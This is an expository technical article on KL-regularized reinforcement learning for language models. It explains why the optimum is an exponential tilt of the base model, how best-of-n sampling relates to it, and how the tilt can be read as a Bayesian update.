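# KL-regularized reinforcement learning, exponential tilting and best-of-n sampling

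## Base models, rewards and KL divergence

KL-regularized reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling are two ways to get outputs with a higher score, or reward, from a language model. KL-regularized reinforcement learning trains the model's weights to produce high-reward outputs, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Best-of-n sampling keeps the weights fixed, draws n outputs for each prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. Both methods are related to exponential tilting, which multiplies the starting probability of each output by the exponential of its reward and rescales the results to sum to one. The exact optimum of the penalized training is an exponential tilt, and best-of-n sampling approximates one under certain conditions.

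According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most systems that train on human judgments as of 2026 include a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert also notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each answer, often use methods related to best-of-n.

### Outputs and their probabilities

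A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole output y given a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early attempt to train a large language model on human choices, treats the model this way, as a distribution over complete outputs for each prompt. For most purposes here, we can ignore the token-by-token process and picture a very long list of possible outputs, each with a probability.

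The base distribution p is that list before any optimization against a reward. Despite the name "base", p often comes from a model that has been trained further after pretraining. For example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) started from a model that had already learned to summarize Reddit posts from human-written examples. p is also called the "reference policy" or "prior".

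A policy π is any distribution over outputs given a prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. A fine-tuned network is a policy, and so is the base model combined with a procedure for choosing among its samples.

### Reward models, proxy reward and gold reward

A reward r(y) is a number that grades an output y. For some tasks a program can compute it, for instance by checking the final answer to a maths problem. For open-ended writing no program can do this, so researchers train a reward model instead. Stiennon and colleagues paid labelers to pick the better of two summaries of the same post. They then trained a language model with an extra output that gives each summary a score, so that the first summary's score minus the second's is the log odds that the labeler picks the first. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeler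 picks the higher-scoring summary, and a difference of 2 to 88%. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these predictions, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shift all their scores so that the initial policy's average is zero.

A reward model imperfectly copies human judgments, which are themselves noisy. In Stiennon et al., labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The literature therefore distinguishes proxy reward, the learned score that a procedure optimizes, from gold reward, the score that represents what people want.

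In practice, nobody observes the gold reward. To study the gap between proxy and gold rewards, Gao and colleagues replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same method with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Such experiments measure only the gap between two learned networks. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) acknowledges that even real human preferences can miss what matters.

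### KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far a policy has moved from the base distribution. For one prompt it is

KL(π || p) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / p(y) ),

with the sum running over all outputs y. In words: draw an output from the policy, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the base, and average over many draws. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

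Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work with a toy model that is handy for getting a feel for the numbers. It has two possible outputs, each with base probability 1/2. Call them A, with reward 1, and B, with reward 0. A policy that returns A three times in four has a KL of

0.75 · log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 · log(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats.

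A policy that always returns A has a KL of log 2, or 0.693 nats, the maximum for any policy over these two outputs.

KL depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(base || policy) averages over the base model's outputs instead of the policy's. It is 0.144 nats for the three-in-four policy, close to the figure above, but infinite for the policy that always returns A, because the base returns B half the time and the policy never does. The penalty uses KL(policy || base), which stays finite when a policy drops outputs but becomes infinite if the policy can return anything to which the base gives probability zero. A policy at finite KL can therefore only redistribute probability among outputs the base model could already produce.

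Real networks give nearly every token some tiny probability, so the KL is rarely infinite in practice, but it can still be large. If the policy always returns an output that the base model would return once in 485 million tries, the KL is 20 nats. Putting the policy first is also convenient in training, because estimating the KL then takes only samples from the model being trained and the log-probabilities both models assign to them.

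KL over whole outputs adds up across tokens, so the size of the shift a reported figure represents depends on output length. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 to 10 nats on 24-token continuations, which is a sizeable shift at each token, whereas 10 nats over a long essay is only a slight one. Some papers report KL per token, and those figures can't be compared directly with whole-output KL.

### Two ways to use a reward

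In KL-regularized reinforcement learning the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to maximize

average reward − β · KL(π || p),

where the KL penalty β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat of divergence. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep exploring and deters it from collapsing onto a single type of output, and it holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge. The collapse does not depend on a bad reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that with no penalty the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward output, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

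Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to steer toward a chosen KL. Lambert's *Course on RLHF and post-training* reports that developers training reasoning models against automatic checks of correctness often dropped the penalty to help learning. For those runs β is zero, and the penalized objective no longer describes the goal of training.

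Once a reward model exists, best-of-n sampling requires no training against it. It draws n independent outputs from the base model, scores each one, and returns the highest scorer. The weights stay the same, but the distribution of answers the user sees changes. In the toy model, best-of-two returns B only when both draws are B, which happens one time in four, so it is exactly the three-in-four policy above. The method has to generate n outputs for every one the user sees, but the extra computation can be worthwhile. OpenAI reports that on WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web, best-of-64 outperformed the reinforcement learning model, perhaps in part because it got to browse many more websites.

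Best-of-n depends only on how the reward ranks the samples, whereas training also depends on the size of the rewards. As Stiennon and colleagues remark, any transformation of the reward that preserves the ordering leaves best-of-n unchanged, so doubling or cubing every score selects the same sample. In the training objective, doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, while cubing every score generally changes the optimum in a way that no adjustment of β can reproduce.

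### Conventions for β and λ

From here on, β is the penalty per nat of KL divergence, and λ = 1/β is the tilt strength, which multiplies the reward inside the exponential. A smaller β gives a stronger tilt. Ziegler's β of 0.1 corresponds to λ = 10, and 0.03 to about 33. These values are meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to have variance 1 under the base model, so at β = 0.1 the penalty per nat was a tenth of a standard deviation of the reward.

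Papers use β for either the KL coefficient or its inverse. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximizes reward minus β times KL, as above. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) divides KL by β instead, so the optimum multiplies base probabilities by exp(β · reward) and β is the tilt strength. Lambert's textbook writes the KL coefficient as λ in its general formula. Aouad and colleagues use β for the noise in labelers' choices, and Gao and colleagues use it for a fitted coefficient in their curves of gold reward. A reader can tell the first two conventions apart by checking whether a larger β moves the policy closer to the base or further away.

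### Plotting reward against KL

Raw reward has arbitrary units, so researchers often report a win rate instead. This is the probability that a policy's output scores higher than a fresh sample from the base model, with ties counting as half. The base model has a win rate of 50% against itself. In the toy model, the three-in-four policy wins 62.5% of the time, and the policy that always returns A wins 75%, because half its comparisons are ties. Human evaluations may use a different baseline. For example, Stiennon and colleagues report a 61% win rate for their smaller model against human-written summaries.

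The reward-versus-KL frontier is the highest average reward attainable at each level of KL. In the toy model, moving from the base to the three-in-four policy raises average reward from 0.5 to 0.75 for 0.131 nats. The next 0.25 of reward takes a further 0.562 nats, and frontiers typically flatten in this way. With two outputs, only one policy favouring A has any given KL, so every such policy is on the frontier. With more outputs, many policies have the same KL but different rewards, so a method can fall short of the frontier. Ziegler and colleagues plotted an early frontier for a 124-million-parameter model, using a sentiment classifier's score as the reward, and compared the results of their training runs with it.

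The other axis shows KL as a proxy for damage to the base model's abilities. A model fine-tuned for cheerful prose may get worse at arithmetic, and nobody can test every ability it had before. Beirami and colleagues state the usual assumption that if the KL from the base model is small, the tuned model largely keeps the base model's capabilities.

The evidence for that assumption is decent but mixed. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on new tasks by reinforcement learning and by supervised learning, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. A quadratic function of KL on the new task accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. However, their formula puts the base distribution first, KL(base || policy), and the toy model shows how much the two orders can differ. *Updating Parametric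 Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) later found a moderate positive correlation between per-token KL and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six data points for each combination of model and task.

Gao and colleagues also argue that KL is a good measure of the amount of optimization within a single method but should not be used to compare methods. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without increasing the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal at low KL. A reward-versus-KL plot still shows which method gets more reward for a given divergence. Reading it as a plot of reward against harm requires assuming that KL measures harm, and this assumption is weakest when the two curves come from different procedures.

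### When the two procedures agree

Penalized training and best-of-n both start from the same base distribution and shift probability toward outputs with higher reward. The result of penalized training depends on the size of the reward differences, while the result of best-of-n depends only on how the outputs rank by reward. This suggests that the two methods cannot always produce the same policy.

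"Penalized training" can mean either the ideal tilt, which is the distribution that exactly maximizes the penalized objective, or the policy that an actual training run produces. The two can differ because the network and the number of samples are finite and the optimizer may stop well short of the maximum. Best-of-n has no such gap, because its sampling rule produces its distribution exactly. If a fine-tuned model and best-of-n behave differently in an experiment, the cause may be a difference between the two ideal distributions or a result of the training run, and comparing only the finished policies cannot separate these causes.

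## Why the best KL-penalized policy is an exponential tilt

Take a single prompt, with base distribution p, reward r and KL penalty β. The ideal tilt is

p_λ(y) = p(y) · exp(λ·r(y)) / Z, with λ = 1/β.

The normalizer Z is the sum of p(y)·exp(λ·r(y)) over all outputs, which equals the average of exp(λ·r) over samples from the base model. The tilted policy scores higher than any other distribution over outputs on average reward minus β times KL. A few lines of algebra prove this and show exactly how much lower any other policy scores.

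### The proof

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the KL divergence between an arbitrary policy π and the tilt, and substitutes the tilt's formula:

KL(π || p_λ) = average over π of log( π(y) / p_λ(y) )

= average over π of [ log( π(y) / p(y) ) − λ·r(y) + log Z ]

= KL(π || p) − λ · (average reward of π) + log Z.

Because log Z is the same number for every output, averaging leaves it unchanged. Multiplying through by β, with β·λ = 1, and rearranging gives

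average reward of π − β·KL(π || p) = β·log Z − β·KL(π || p_λ).

The left side is the training objective, and only the last term on the right depends on π. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum, β·log Z, at π = p_λ. Every other policy falls short of that maximum by β times its KL divergence from the tilt.

We can check this with the toy model from the previous section, where A is worth 1, B is worth 0 and each has base probability 1/2. The policy that chooses A with probability 3/4 is the tilt at λ = log 3, about 1.10, so β is about 0.91. There Z = (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and the best objective is 0.91 × log 2 = 0.631. The base distribution scores 0.5. The policy that always returns A scores 1 − 0.91 × 0.693 = 0.369, so at this β the policy with the highest reward scores lower than the base distribution. The base distribution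 and the always-A policy fall short of the best objective by 0.131 and 0.262, which are 0.91 times their KL divergences from the tilt, 0.144 and 0.288 nats.

The proof requires Z to be finite, which is guaranteed if the reward has an upper bound or if there are finitely many possible outputs. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives the same identity for the finite-output case. The proof requires nothing else of the reward, which can be jagged, wrong or badly scaled.

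The maximization also ranges over every distribution, including ones that no neural network could represent. Dymetman points out that within a limited family of policies, such as those one architecture can produce, the policy with the highest objective is the one with the smallest KL(π || p_λ). KL-penalized training therefore has p_λ as its target, even when the family does not contain it.

### Fixing the KL instead of the penalty

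Researchers sometimes set a budget Δ and maximize average reward over policies with KL(π || p) ≤ Δ. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the unique solution is again a tilt, with λ set so that its KL divergence from p equals Δ.

This follows from the result above. Suppose the tilt at strength λ has a KL of exactly Δ, and let π be any policy within the budget. The objective of π cannot exceed the tilt's, so

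reward of π ≤ reward of p_λ − β·(Δ − KL(π || p)) ≤ reward of p_λ.

As λ increases from zero, the tilts therefore trace out the whole reward-versus-KL frontier. In the toy model, a KL budget of 0.131 nats corresponds to λ = log 3. Raising the budget above 0.693 nats has no effect, because that is the KL of always returning A.

Yang and colleagues show that if a policy stays within the budget and its average reward is within ε of the tilt's, its KL divergence from the tilt is at most λ·ε. Any method that nearly reaches the frontier must therefore produce a distribution close to the tilt. The guarantee weakens as λ grows. At λ = 10, a policy with a reward gap of 0.01 is within 0.1 nats of the tilt, but a gap of 1 allows 10 nats, which barely constrains the policy.

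### The slope of the frontier

Log Z contains most of what one wants to know about the tilts. Write R(λ) for the average reward under the tilt and V(λ) for the variance of the reward under it. Differentiating log Z with respect to λ gives

d(log Z)/dλ = Σ r(y)·p(y)·exp(λ·r(y)) / Z = R(λ).

Differentiating again gives the average of r² minus the square of the average of r, so dR/dλ = V(λ). Variance is never negative, so average reward rises with λ unless all the outputs the base can produce have the same reward.

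For the KL, taking the logarithm of p_λ(y)/p(y) and averaging over the tilt yields

KL(p_λ || p) = λ·R(λ) − log Z.

Its derivative is R + λV − R = λV. Dividing dR/dλ by this gives the slope of the frontier:

dR/dKL = V / (λV) = 1/λ = β.

At the optimum, the extra reward from a little more KL equals the extra penalty. If the reward gain were larger, the policy could do better by moving further from the base. The slope of reward against KL falls as λ rises, so the frontier is always steepest at the base and flattens from there. In the toy model, the slope is infinite at the base, 0.91 reward units per nat at the three-in-four policy, and close to zero near always-A.

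The slope also determines how to divide a KL budget across prompts. Yang and colleagues limit the KL on each prompt separately, so every prompt gets its own λ. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) limits the average KL over prompts, so all prompts share one λ. The reward gained per small unit of added KL is then the same on every prompt, and prompts whose outputs vary widely in reward use more of the KL. For small λ, the KL on a prompt is about λ²/2 times the variance of its reward under the base policy.

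The shortfall identity also gives the size of the gain. Applying it to the base distribution and subtracting yields

R(λ) − R(0) = β · [ KL(p_λ || p) + KL(p || p_λ) ],

which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive as the exact limit of reward improvement. In the toy model, 0.91 × (0.131 + 0.144) recovers the gain of 0.25. They also rewrite the gain as the covariance, under the base model, between r and exp(λ·r)/Z. This makes it possible to estimate the frontier without training anything: sample from the base, score the samples, and reweight them by exp(λ·r).

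The estimate is reliable only for moderate tilts. However large λ is, reweighting n samples can't produce an average reward above the highest reward among them, or a KL estimate above log n, which is 6.9 nats for a thousand samples. Zhang notes that a finite sample underestimates β·log Z on average, and that a smaller β makes the exponential average more sensitive to rare high rewards.

### What the tilt does to individual outputs

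Z cancels when one compares two outputs of the same prompt:

p_λ(y) / p_λ(y′) = [ p(y) / p(y′) ] · exp( λ·(r(y) − r(y′)) ).

The tilt multiplies the odds between two outputs by the exponential of λ times their reward difference. Two outputs with equal reward therefore keep the odds they had under the base model, and adding a constant to every reward has no effect. An output with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability under the tilted policy.

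At the penalty Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the exact tilt multiplies the odds of one output over another by e¹⁰, about 22,000, if its reward is one standard deviation higher. At their penalty for Reddit summaries, the factor is about 3 × 10¹⁴.

Since p_λ(y)/p(y) = exp(λ·r(y) − log Z), the tilt makes an output more likely if its reward is above β·log Z and less likely if its reward is below it. This threshold is close to the base model's average reward when λ is near zero, and it rises toward the maximum reward as λ grows. A weak tilt can therefore raise the probability of a middling output that a stronger tilt would push below its base-model probability.

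At λ = 0 the tilt is the base distribution. As λ goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the outputs with the highest reward, in the proportions the base model gave them. Dymetman's example has five outputs with base probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, of which the first three are correct. Strengthening the tilt takes the distribution toward 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0, which is the base model with its wrong answers filtered out. With β set to exactly zero, all distributions over the three correct outputs score equally, so always giving the same correct output does as well as preserving the mixture. An arbitrarily small penalty breaks the tie among these in favour of the mixture.

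For a reward that is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^λ. Suppose the base model solves a problem 10% of the time. Reaching 99% means raising the odds from 1:9 to 99:1, a factor of 891, so λ = 6.8. The KL is 2.22 nats. At 100%, the KL is log 10, or 2.30 nats, and no tilt on this problem can exceed that.

### Normally distributed rewards and the square-root bound

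Suppose the rewards of base samples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The average of exp(λ·r) is then exp(λ²σ²/2), and the identities above do the rest:

log Z = λ²σ²/2

average reward under the tilt = d(log Z)/dλ = λσ²

KL(p_λ || p) = λ·λσ² − λ²σ²/2 = λ²σ²/2.

Eliminating λ gives

gain = σ·√(2·KL).

The variance does not change with λ, so tilting shifts the bell curve toward higher reward without changing its shape. A KL of one nat raises the mean reward by 1.41 standard deviations, and four nats raise it by 2.83, so doubling the gain requires four times the KL.

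Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that average reward rose roughly linearly with √KL during training. Korbak and colleagues list this among the findings their account of KL-penalized training did not explain. If reward is roughly normally distributed under the starting policy, ideal exponential tilts would produce this pattern. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because trained policies need not be tilts.

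The normal approximation also fails far from the centre. At λ = 10 and σ = 1, the formulas give an average reward ten standard deviations above the base model's average, with a KL divergence of 50 nats. A base model with normal rewards would produce a reward that high about once in 10²³ samples, so nobody can draw enough samples to check whether the normal curve holds that far out.

For a wider class of rewards the square-root formula survives as an upper limit. A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every λ, the log of the average of exp(λ·(r − mean)) under the base is at most λ²σ²/2. Roughly, its tails are no fatter than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². Since no policy can beat the peak of the objective, any policy π and any λ > 0 satisfy

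gain of π ≤ KL(π || p)/λ + λσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, and inserting that value gives

gain of π ≤ σ·√(2·KL(π || p)).

Mroueh proves this bound for language-model policies from standard results on concentration of measure. It applies to the ideal tilt, best-of-n and any policy that training produces. In the toy model σ is 1/2, so at 0.131 nats the bound on the gain is 0.256, and the three-in-four policy achieves 0.25. At 0.693 nats the bound is 0.589 and the true maximum is 0.5.

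With sub-Gaussian rewards, no algorithm can exceed the ceiling. Mroueh observes that the ceiling rises only if the base model's rewards have fatter tails, and proves a looser bound for such cases, σ·√(2·KL) + c·KL, where c measures how fat the upper tail is. Reward models typically end in a linear layer that doesn't limit the score, so their design doesn't rule out fat tails.

The gain from tilting depends heavily on the tail of the base reward distribution. If base rewards are exponentially distributed with standard deviation 1, the tilted distribution is also exponential, with a larger mean. A KL divergence of 10 nats then gives a gain of about 12.6 standard deviations, compared with 4.5 for normally distributed rewards. As λ approaches 1, Z goes to infinity, and for λ ≥ 1 the tilted distribution does not exist. A real model with finitely many outputs has a finite Z, but its tilted distribution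 can still concentrate on extremely rare outputs as λ passes through values near 1.

The √KL scaling is exact for normal rewards. In that case, both KL divergences in the exact formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues equal λ²σ²/2, and their sum times β is λσ², the same value the square-root law gives. The formula does show that the scaling isn't universal, since it fails for exponential rewards, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues go too far when they describe the formula as disproving the scaling.

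### Tilting one token at a time

Sampling from the tilt in the ordinary way, token by token, requires its next-token probabilities. For a prefix s, let G(s) be the average of exp(λ·r) over the complete outputs the base model would generate from s onward. Summing p(y)·exp(λ·r(y))/Z over all outputs that begin with s gives the tilt's probability of that beginning, p(s)·G(s)/Z. Dividing the value for s followed by the token a by the value for s leaves

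p_λ(a | s) = p(a | s) · G(sa) / G(s).

G of a prefix is the expected value of exp(λ·r) when the reference policy completes that prefix. The tilted policy multiplies the reference probability of each next token by G after the token divided by G before it. When these ratios are multiplied along a whole output y, the intermediate values of G cancel. This leaves exp(λ·r(y))/Z, because G of the finished output is exp(λ·r(y)) and G of the empty prefix is Z.

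Zhang writes the same rule in logarithms. The soft value F(s) = β·log G(s) is a kind of optimistic average of the reward still to come, and β times the log of the ratio of the tilt's next-token probability to the base's equals F(sa) − F(s). *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* treats this as a textbook identity but warns that the log-ratio between two arbitrary models can't be read as a change in soft value, because only the exact tilt satisfies the rule.

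The exact tilt weights each token by G, the average of exp(λ × reward) over its continuations. This can favor different tokens than exponentiating the average reward would. Suppose the first token is equally likely to be X or W. After X the reward is always 0.5. After W it is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.4. At λ = 5, G is 12.2 after X and 60.0 after W, so the exact tilt picks W 83% of the time. A rule that exponentiated the average reward would weight X by exp(2.5) and W by exp(2.0), and pick X 62% of the time.

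*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses average continuation reward in this way. Its rule is optimal for a different objective, which penalizes KL at each token and assumes the base model writes the rest of the output. Advantage-based training updates are similar, and Zhang shows that their token-level optimum generally differs from the exponential tilt over whole outputs.

Lowering the sampling temperature generally does not produce the exponential tilt, even when the reward is the base model's own log-probability of an output. Tomihari and Sato (2026) study this reward in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. The tilt is then the base distribution over whole outputs raised to the power 1 + λ and rescaled, whereas a lower temperature raises each next-token probability to that power and rescales at every step. Let λ = 1, and suppose the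 first token is A or B with probability 1/2 each, where A has one possible continuation and B has ten equally likely ones. Lowering the temperature leaves A and B equally likely, but the tilt makes A ten times as likely as B, since 0.5² is ten times 10 × 0.05². Tomihari and Sato prove that the discrepancy depends on how spread out the continuations of each token are, which cannot be determined from the next-token probabilities alone.

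#### Why the ratios are hard to compute

G(s) is an average over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 100 tokens left to generate, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ continuations. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) notes that, given exact values of G, sampling from the tilt would take time proportional to the length of the output. However, obtaining those values is usually intractable.

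The tilted policy can be hard to compute exactly or to sample from. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) studies forcing an output to end at a given length, which is the limit of the tilt as the KL penalty goes to zero, for a reward of 1 at that length and 0 elsewhere. The proof builds a model that writes out a truth assignment for a logical formula and then stops immediately if the assignment satisfies it. The probability of stopping there encodes the number of satisfying assignments, so computing the normalizer exactly is at least as hard as counting them, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that samplers that can only draw next tokens and query an approximate reward on prefixes can need time exponential in the output length.

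These are worst cases, and some tilts are easy to sample from. If the highest possible reward r_max is known, we can draw whole outputs from the base model and accept each with probability exp(λ·(r(y) − r_max)). The accepted outputs follow the tilt exactly. For the problem that the base model solves 10% of the time, the tilt that reaches 99% accuracy takes about ten draws per accepted output. The method becomes impractical when high-reward outputs are rare, because the expected number of draws is exp(λ·r_max)/Z, which can approach 1/p, where p is the base model's probability of producing one of the best outputs.

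The token rule assumes that the text so far and the chosen token fully determine what comes next. This assumption fails when a model calls a tool with random outputs, such as a search engine whose results vary. A tilt over whole transcripts would then also raise the probability of search results that happen to lead to high reward, which no policy can do. Zhang gives a corrected rule that averages over tool outputs at their true probabilities and tilts only the model's own tokens.

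### Where the result comes from

The theorem is much older than language models. In the form

β·log( average over p of exp(r/β) ) = maximum over π of [ average reward − β·KL(π || p) ]

it goes by the name of the Gibbs variational principle, or the Donsker–Varadhan formula after work that the two mathematicians published in 1975. In statistical physics, negative reward plays the part of energy and β the part of temperature. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) uses the same identity with the sign of λ reversed, where the tilt shifts probability toward low rewards and describes a pessimistic planner.

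Control theory took up the idea in the mid-2000s. Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* treated a class of control problems as statistical mechanics, with noise as the temperature. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* let a controller change a system's transition probabilities at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the system's uncontrolled behaviour. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that this cost is needed because the controller would otherwise jump straight to the lowest-cost state, just as a language model trained without a penalty would always produce its highest-reward output.

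Todorov's optimal controller multiplies each uncontrolled transition probability by the "desirability" of the next state and rescales. The token rule does the same, with G as the desirability. His main technical point, that desirability satisfies a linear equation, also holds here. G(s) is the average of G(sa) over next tokens a drawn from the base, whereas the equation for F contains a logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

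*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gathered this work into a framework that treats choosing actions as statistical inference. The correspondence between the two is exact when actions have deterministic consequences, as in plain text generation, and approximate otherwise.

In language modelling, the penalized objective was in use before its closed-form solution attracted attention. Korbak and colleagues trace the objective to work by Jaques and colleagues on sequence generation in 2017 and dialogue in 2019, and then to Ziegler and colleagues. In their 2022 paper, they present the exponential tilt as the target of the whole procedure and interpret it as a Bayesian posterior, which goes beyond the theorem.

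Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turned the formula around. At the tilt,

r(y) = β·log( p_λ(y) / p(y) ) + β·log Z.

For two outputs to the same prompt, log Z cancels, so the difference in their rewards is β times the difference in their log-ratios. DPO treats this reward difference as the log odds that a labeler chooses one output over the other, as a reward model does. It can therefore fit a policy's probabilities directly to human comparisons, without training a separate reward model or computing Z. *How to post-train on a surrogate* notes that if labelers' choices do follow those log odds, DPO's ideal solution is the same tilt that penalized reinforcement learning aims at.

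Other training methods fit the same equation by least squares and differ mainly in how they handle Z. According to Zhang, REBEL cancels Z by subtracting pairs of outputs, while two methods that use preference scores instead of raw reward approximate the normalizing term, SPPO by replacing it with the constant 1/2 and GPO by dropping it.

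## Whether the tilt is a Bayesian update on the base model

Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis before seeing some evidence (the prior) by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis were true (the likelihood). Rescaling the products to sum to one gives the posterior. The exponential tilt has the same form, with the base distribution as the prior and exp(λ·r) as the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues argue that KL-penalized training is approximate Bayesian inference, and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for thinking about it.

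### The argument step by step

1. The base distribution p is a prior over outputs.
2. The evidence is the assumption that the policy is optimal for the reward, and exp(λ·r(y)) measures how well an output y fits that assumption.
3. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior p(y)·exp(λ·r(y))/Z, which is the tilt.
4. KL-penalized training minimizes the divergence KL(policy || tilt), so it fits a network to the posterior. Statisticians call this kind of fitting variational inference.

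Steps 3 and 4 are algebra contained in the shortfall identity in the previous section. Steps 1 and 2 are interpretation, and even if they hold, the trained model is close to the posterior only if training gets close to the minimum.

Korbak and colleagues support this reading with two observations. First, training on reward alone leads to the collapse described earlier, which they call distribution collapse. They cite work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation where such training made text less fluent and less varied. Second, generative distributional control, which matches a target distribution but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, performs about as well as KL-penalized training. They conclude that KL-penalized training works because it matches a distribution, and that maximizing reward is incidental. These observations show that an anchor to the base model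 helps, but the results would be the same if the anchor merely kept training stable, so they don't establish that the posterior is the right target.

Whether or not the tilt is a Bayesian update, reading it as one is useful because it separates two possible causes of a bad result. The target distribution may not capture what people want, or training may not reach that distribution.

### Is reward a log-likelihood?

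A likelihood is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, but exp(λ·r(y)) can. If the reward has a maximum r_max, subtracting r_max from the reward leaves the tilt unchanged and puts the weight exp(λ·(r(y) − r_max)) between 0 and 1. This weight is the acceptance probability of the rejection sampler in the previous section.

Every tilt with a bounded reward is therefore the base model conditioned on some event. This result is weak because the event may be just the sampler's random decision to accept a sample. The Bayesian interpretation is useful only when the event is one we care about, such as the answer being correct.

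In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest making the tilt a Bayesian update by asking people for the probability that an output has some yes-or-no property and using the logarithm of their estimate as the reward. At λ = 1 the tilt multiplies p(y) by that probability, just as conditioning on the property does. At λ = 2 it multiplies by the square, as if two independent judges had both said yes, and at λ = 10 as if ten had. If the estimates for two outputs are 90% and 50%, the tilt multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 1.8 at λ = 1 and by about 360 at λ = 10. But the ten judgments are all the same estimate, so a large λ counts one piece of evidence many times.

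For ordinary reward models, which learn from comparisons, the tilt matches a Bayesian update less closely. If a labeler compares y with a fixed rival whose score is r₀, the labeler picks y with probability e^(r−r₀) / (1 + e^(r−r₀)). This is close to e^(r−r₀) only when the rival is much better than y. So at λ = 1 the tilt roughly conditions the base model on a labeler preferring its output to a much better one. Even this interpretation depends on the scale of the scores, so it generally fails once researchers rescale them, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

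The Bayesian account does not determine λ. In ordinary inference, the likelihood fixes the strength of the update, but here the developer chooses it. Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective gives limited guidance on choosing such settings.

Tomihari and Sato study the case where the reward is the base model's own log-probability. The tilt then sharpens the base distribution without adding new evidence, so it is not a Bayesian update, but it can still improve the model by making good answers easier to find. They cite work by Karan and Du in which sampling from the tilted distribution, with no training, gave reasoning accuracy competitive with reinforcement learning. Tomihari and Sato show that the gain in true reward depends on the covariance between true reward and the model's own log-probability, so sharpening helps where the model's confidence correlates with correctness.

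### Rewards that are only right or wrong

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, everything has an exact formula. Let s be the base model's success rate on a prompt. The normalizer is Z = 1 − s + s·exp(λ), and the tilt's success rate is

s·exp(λ) / (1 − s + s·exp(λ)).

At λ = 4, a base success rate of 1% becomes 36%, 10% becomes 86%, and 50% becomes 98%. A single λ thus leads to very different success rates on different prompts. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate instead and solving for λ. A target of 90% requires λ = 4.4 if the base rate is 10%, λ = 2.2 if it is 50%, and no tilt if it is already 90%. This method requires estimating the base rate first.

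The Bayesian reading is clearest in this case, where the tilt is the base model conditioned on a pass from a checker that accepts every correct answer and a fraction exp(−λ) of the wrong ones. At λ = 4.4, that fraction is about 1 in 81. If the real checker makes no mistakes, conditioning on its verdict means letting λ go to infinity, so using any positive KL penalty amounts to updating on weaker evidence than the developer has.

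Dymetman calls the infinite-λ limit the filtered model and proves that it is the closest always-correct distribution to the base. For any always-correct policy q,

KL(q || base) = log(1/s) + KL(q || filtered).

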